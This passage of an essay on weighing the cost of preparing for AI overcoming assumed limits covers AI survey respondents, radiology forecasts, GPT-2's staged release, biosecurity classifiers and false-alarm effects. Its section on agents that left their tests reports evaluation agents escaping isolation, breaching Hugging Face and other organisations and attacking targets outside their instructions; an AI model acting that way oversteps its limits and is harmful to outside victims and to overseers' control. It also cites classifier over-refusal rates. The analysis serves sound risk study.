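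A second preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), gives higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and 40% for Mechanical Turk. If real people fail as often online as in person, and AI always fails, the AI shares are about 4%, 8% and 39%. These shares would be lower if real people online were more careless. The two preprints differ on how much AI there is on the better platforms, but both report by far the most on Mechanical Turk.

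Survey researchers have wrongly blamed machines before. A 2022 paper concluded that less than 3% of the responses in its Mechanical Turk sample came from people. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, later tested respondents with a record of bad data by showing them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name. When his team invited suspicious respondents to video calls, the callers were people who had joined surveys meant for Americans because they wanted to earn money.

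Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, explain why an ability that works so well in an experiment could be rare in practice. Westwood sent his AI respondent to his own survey. To earn money on a managed panel, it would need an account with a believable history and would have to complete many surveys without arousing suspicion, while the company compared its behaviour and device with other respondents'. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do that for long. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. Even so, the distinction between passing one survey and lasting on a panel is a good one, and Westwood's results don't contradict it.

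The limit on imitating a respondent had therefore fallen by late 2025, but most of the loss had not occurred by the following spring. Barriers unrelated to what a model can write stood in the way, such as identity checks and payments so small that fraud is barely worth the trouble. A researcher who knows that the limit has fallen still needs to estimate the chance that these barriers will fail too. If that chance is 5% in the next year, it is just above the history teacher's 4% threshold, so someone with her costs should prepare. The delay is also no reason to put off preparing. Retraction Watch quotes Gordon as saying that he could once predict the next year of online sampling with some confidence but would now hesitate to predict a couple of months.

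Preparing would cost little here. Respondents from panels that a company recruits and manages itself cost more, but Gordon and his co-authors found that they were the cheapest per usable answer, so researchers should hire them even if no AI ever takes a survey. Westwood has suggested going back to student samples and to respondents recruited by postal address, which would be slower and reach fewer kinds of people. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), he also says that the technology to verify real participants already exists and that only the will to use it is missing.

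### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, two AI developers testing how well their models could attack computer systems wrongly assumed that a model under test could not reach a real organisation. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that agents from one of its evaluations had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

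Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations. Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real target, but the model also needed hacking ability to do much harm there. Anthropic can hardly have underestimated that ability in general, since it started Project Glasswing in April because of it. At Hugging Face the isolation failed too. METR's account doesn't say so directly, but the scale of the joint attack suggests that the testers also underestimated what hundreds of agents would do together. On this evidence,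 misconfiguration is the main explanation for Anthropic's breaches, while misconfiguration and underestimation probably both contributed to OpenAI's.

This matters for estimating p, because the claim "the model cannot get out" depends as much on whether people have set up the test correctly as on what the AI can do. Such a limit can fail because somebody made a mistake, even if no model has improved. A developer that runs thousands of tests should expect some mistakes, however good its record.

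The incidents delayed the developers' work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to a training run on 20 September in which an agent reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

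Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so not all of it should be attributed to the incident.

None of this stopped business for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the first pause. On the same day Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to TNW, so the attack had not destroyed the company's value. The pauses were also partly overdue preparation, since developers spent those weeks on safeguards that they could have built before the tests. That work costs more when training has stopped and a senator is asking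 questions.

OpenAI did not learn that its agents could do this until about a week after they had done it. Anthropic's breaches went back to April but became public only after the Hugging Face attack, so other developers lost up to three months in which they might have checked their own tests. Reporting such incidents promptly would be a small burden compared with a two-week pause.

The July losses may not be typical of later ones. In simulations that AISI reported in September, an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

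### Why the losses were recoverable

| | CAPTCHAs | Online surveys | Agents under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people assumed** | Programs can't recognise objects in photographs | Coherent answers come from people | Models can't reach real organisations |
| **When it failed** | Gradually, 2016 to 2024 | 2025 | April to July 2026 |
| **Known loss** | Visitors' time; fake accounts that nobody has counted | Little outside Mechanical Turk | At least four organisations breached; weeks of training |
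| **Preparation** | Background checks, at some cost to privacy | Better panels at a higher price per answer | Stricter isolation and prompt reporting |
| **Repair** | Delete the accounts and change the test | Repeat the survey, if anyone notices | Fix the systems and resume training |

Three cases are too few to conclude from the last row that L is usually small. If one in five failures of this kind caused permanent harm, the chance of seeing none in three cases would still be 51%, and if one in 100 did, it would be 97%. The average loss can also depend almost entirely on a case that hasn't happened yet. If 99 failures each cause a loss of 1 unit and the hundredth causes a loss of 10,000, the average is about 101, but anyone who has seen only three will probably estimate it at 1. The table is also biased toward smaller losses, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to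 record it.

This arithmetic doesn't show that a hundredth case exists. That claim needs separate evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has such evidence for human extinction, and the three cases don't help settle that dispute.

They are more informative about ordinary losses. In each case, other defences or the modest aims of whoever got through limited the damage after the AI limit no longer held. An estimate of L that assumes nothing else limits the damage will therefore usually be too high. The people who relied on the limit also bore only part of the loss. Website visitors spent the hours on photographs of buses, and Hugging Face bore some of the loss from an OpenAI evaluation it had no part in designing. Like the teacher who bore only a tenth of L, developers and websites had too little reason to prepare.

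Von Ahn and colleagues' contrast between a CAPTCHA and an encrypted message helps identify the limits for which these cases are a poor guide. A CAPTCHA only has to work when someone takes it, so its failure harms only what comes afterwards, and a website that notices can limit the loss by changing the test. The history teacher is in a similar position, because an essay-writing AI released in 2022 doesn't undermine the marks she gave in 2020. Surveys are a little worse, because a researcher who learns that AI has contaminated last year's data may be unable to tell which answers to remove, and other people may already have relied on the results.

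A pathogen outbreak goes on spreading after everyone knows where it came from, so noticing the failure doesn't end the harm. The official worried about AI-designed pathogens can learn from Hugging Face how little notice he might get, but he has to estimate L from past pandemics, as he did when he capped it at the cost of Covid-19.

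## What it has cost to prepare too early or for nothing

Claimed limits that AI has overcome give some idea of L. The useful cases for estimating C, the cost of preparing, are those where experts told people to get ready, but the limit held or AI overcame it later than expected. Radiology has one of the longest records.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

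Ten years later, the United States is short of radiologists. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for them, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models in its radiology department, yet it has gone from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400, according to The Decoder.

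Training programmes ignored Hinton's advice. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the programmes increased their places by about a third between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449. If they had skipped five yearly intakes of about 1,200, the country would now have about 6,000 fewer radiologists, equal to 16% of the 38,306 practising in 2022. That is a rough value of C for the precaution Hinton recommended. The actual loss was much smaller, because it came only from students who heard such forecasts and chose something else.

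Some medical students have said that AI put them off radiology. Ridley, in *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*, describes a survey of 322 Canadian medical students in March 2018. Seventy ranked radiology first, and 84 said they would have done so without AI, so AI had put off a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked it first. Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* gives almost the same proportion for 463 American students, of whom 17.7% ranked radiology first and 21.4% would have done so without AI. In São Paulo, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* found only 26 students who had ever considered the field, 11 of whom had dropped it because of AI. The survey questions about AI may have prompted some of the worry, and students often change their plans.

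A student who avoids radiology reduces the number of radiologists only if a training place stays empty. Applications rose by 38.8% in the 2017–18 admissions cycle, according to HealthExec, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a radiologist who calls the programmes among the most competitive in medicine. Most of the students who avoided radiology therefore probably made room for others. They may still have missed a career they would have preferred, and the programmes may have lost some of their best candidates.

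The shortage has other causes that are easier to document. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, while the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage to stagnant funding for training places, early retirements and more scans. Students also had reasons to avoid radiology before Hinton spoke, as the job market had reached its low point in 2013–14, according to AuntMinnie's *Is demand for radiologists rising?* The forecast therefore seems to account for little of the shortage, though its full effect may not have appeared yet. Radiologists train for six or seven years after medical school, so students who turned away in 2018 would only recently have started work.

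The fear has also persisted after the forecast failed. In a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents, summarised by RT Medical, AI had discouraged 33% of those interested in radiology and encouraged 13%. Programmes in the United States offered 5% more places in March 2026 than a year earlier, but fewer people applied, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). If there are ever fewer applicants than places, each student who is put off applying will mean one fewer radiologist.

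Hinton was partly right about the software. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites, for example, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But such models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy on scans from other hospitals, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. Interpreting images is also only part of the job, taking up 36% of hospital radiologists' time in one 2012 study. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

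American health officials had already trusted such software too early once. From 2001 the public insurer Medicare paid doctors $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with computer assistance, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Acting as though the software had overcome a limit therefore led to needless procedures on patients. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

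Stopping training was a poor precaution even for someone who took the forecast seriously. If AI had replaced radiologists in 2021, the five extra intakes would have left about 6,000 doctors needing to retrain, a real loss. But if the forecast was wrong and those intakes had been cancelled, patients would have faced waits for scans for most of a decade. Programmes could also expect plenty of notice, because regulators and insurers would have to accept the software before hospitals could dismiss anyone. With s that low, it was better to keep training radiologists and teach them to use AI.

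### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only a much smaller version at first, and warned in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

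By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes tests by outside partners. Readers in a Cornell University study gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that people could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

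The precaution also had limited effect. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing to train. After that, a determined spammer could get a similar model elsewhere while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

The direct drawback of the delay was that for nine months most outside researchers could not examine the full model, look for faults in it or reproduce OpenAI's results. That was a nuisance, but it ended when OpenAI published the model, and researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime. OpenAI also used the delay to try out ways of detecting machine-written text and sharing a model with selected partners.

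The episode may have done more lasting harm to the credibility of later warnings. Headlines reduced the announcement to an AI "too dangerous to release", and people who doubt warnings about newer models still bring it up. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. People remember OpenAI for a mistaken claim that was more confident than its own, much as they remember Rutherford for a broader claim than his. Nobody seems to have measured how much the episode reduced trust.

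The fear itself was not foolish either, because the abilities OpenAI prepared for did arrive, though in later models. Within a few years machines could write the history teacher's essays, and by 2025 Westwood's AI respondent could impersonate survey participants. If the planning period was 2019, the delay was a false alarm. If it was five or six years, the delay looks early. C differs little between the two descriptions, because the delay restricted access for only nine months.

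### Safeguards against biological weapons

In 2025, some developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. They faced the same choice with a much larger L. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. These were mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers.

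Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports that a research version used 23.7% more computing power and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. The successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed far less computing power. These figures are averages over all users, but the burden falls unevenly, and a virology student may run into the classifiers every week while someone who asks for recipes never notices them.

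An experiment that summer tested how much help the models gave without such safeguards. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

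Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks in the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they got at least as far as the others at almost every intermediate step. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

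So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks suggests that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

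Suppose that, before seeing these results, a worried official thought it equally likely that AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing or made no difference. By a rough calculation, the numbers who finished favour "no difference" by about 2.4 to 1, so he should now put the chance of no difference at about 70% and the chance of doubling at about 30%. If his estimate of the danger depended entirely on that question, he should cut it by about two-fifths, for example from 1% to 0.6%. With $10 trillion at stake, a safeguard that cost $1 billion and prevented a tenth of the harm would break even at a risk of 0.1%, so he should still want it.

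The trial could also have understated the danger. Hong and colleagues gave participants only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, though having the laboratory and materials supplied would have made the task easier than in real life. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Practised users, people with some scientific training and newer models might all do better.

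The models did change. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated its models as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. This is the company's own assessment, and well-resourced groups pose a different danger from lone novices. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

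On present evidence, the 2025 safeguards seem early. They may have prevented very little in their first summer, if the people they stopped were like Hong's participants. But a developer who planned for two years would have needed them before that period ended. The extra year used some computing and led to some wrongly refused requests, but it also gave Anthropic experience making the classifiers cheaper and more accurate. Anthropic could have done some of that work in the laboratory without refusing anyone, so only part of the improvement counts in favour of early use.

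Waiting for the trial's results before adding safeguards would not have been safe. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when developers already had newer models. A developer that added safeguards only after such a trial would always be relying on evidence about its previous models.

### What false alarms do to the next warning

Even an inexpensive false alarm may do harm later if people respond less to the next warning. American tornado warnings provide the best evidence because there are thousands of them and most are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after allowing for other differences. They found that the harm from additional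 false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more readily.

It is less clear how people learn to ignore the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor and colleagues found that people had little idea how often warnings in their county were false, but those in counties with more false alarms were still less likely to have taken protective action. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to take shelter. They also found that missed tornadoes damaged trust, so forecasters can't protect their reputation just by withholding warnings.

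This effect increases C in the break-even rule. Suppose a false alarm would make the teacher's school so sceptical that her next exam prevented two-fifths of the harm instead of half. If the limit has a 10% chance of falling during the next course, the expected loss is 1 unit, on top of the 2 units for the unnecessary exam. Her break-even probability rises from 4% to about 6%. The effect is worth counting, but it would rarely change a decision that was not already close.

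Tornado warnings come from a single agency with a public record, but warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and listeners may blame all of them for one person's mistake. A trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic recalls Hinton's failed forecast, then discusses Hinton's more recent warnings about human extinction. The trainee admits that he can't disprove them, but he plainly finds them harder to take seriously.

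How a warning expresses uncertainty also matters. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Volunteers followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but a modest cut in false alarms did not help much. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions. People who are told there is "a 20% chance of ice" have less reason to feel deceived if the night is mild.

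### When a false alarm should lower p

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who stop listening after several false alarms are often reasoning badly. He imagines a doctor warning a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it without harm, and the same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had warned each time only that the next dose might be dangerous, and Alexander thinks that anyone who gives such warnings has to be wrong several times in order to warn before the harm. He thinks critics of AI regulation make the patient's mistake when they point out that earlier, smaller models turned out to be safe.

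He also shows that a few uneventful trials can prove little. Suppose two theories are equally likely, one giving each step a 2% chance of disaster and the other no chance. After three steps without disaster, the first theory is still 48.5% likely. But if someone had said the chance was 90% each time, three steps without disaster would leave almost no reason to believe him. So listeners should withdraw their trust more slowly from a person who warned of a small chance than from one who was nearly certain.

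The drug example assumes that some dose must be fatal, but an AI limit may hold for the whole planning period. A fairer test would allow for that. Suppose models will pass through ten levels of ability in that period, with a 50% chance that none is dangerous. If any is, each level is equally likely to be the first dangerous one.

| Levels passed safely | Chance that a dangerous level lies ahead | Chance that the next level is dangerous |
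|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Every false alarm makes it less likely that the danger will arrive within the period at all, so Alexander's opponents are right to grow more confident in the limit. But Alexander is right that the next level also becomes more likely to be the dangerous one, because fewer levels remain where the danger could be. With a break-even probability of 4%, preparing would be worthwhile at every level, including the tenth, when a further false alarm would still be ten times as likely as a hit. If each round of preparation were expensive enough to raise the break-even probability to 10%, preparing would never be worthwhile.

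The second column is right only if the danger is equally likely at every level. If the warner had good reason to expect it at one of the first three levels, passing all three safely should lower p for the next one as well. The estimated chance of disaster can also fall when the risk does not grow with each step. Under Alexander's two theories, the chance at the next step starts at 1% and falls to 0.91% after nine quiet steps. His own example is a pundit who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. That outcome does not become more likely each time she predicts it, so her failed predictions should count against her.

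The absence of harm is also poor evidence that a danger wasn't real when people prepared for it. If a safeguard stops nine attacks in ten, a year without harm is almost as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. Programmers spent years correcting computer systems before 2000, so the lack of disasters that January doesn't show that the fault they corrected would have been harmless.

By these standards, Hinton should lose the most credibility for his forecast, since he was nearly certain and gave a date. The forecast's failure should lower p for the replacement of radiologists over the next few years, because the obstacles included insurance and law, which better image analysis does not remove. It has much less bearing on whether AI could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was tentative, so OpenAI should lose little credibility for its failure, which provides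 almost no evidence about models thousands of times larger.

The developers who could not rule out biological misuse in 2025 gave no probability, so no outcome could have shown that they were wrong. That protects them from being accused of a false alarm the first time or two, but if they repeat the warning for every new model, people will probably start to treat it as a formality. Developers who published a probability with each warning would sometimes be embarrassed by it, but people could then judge how strongly years without misuse count as evidence against the warnings.
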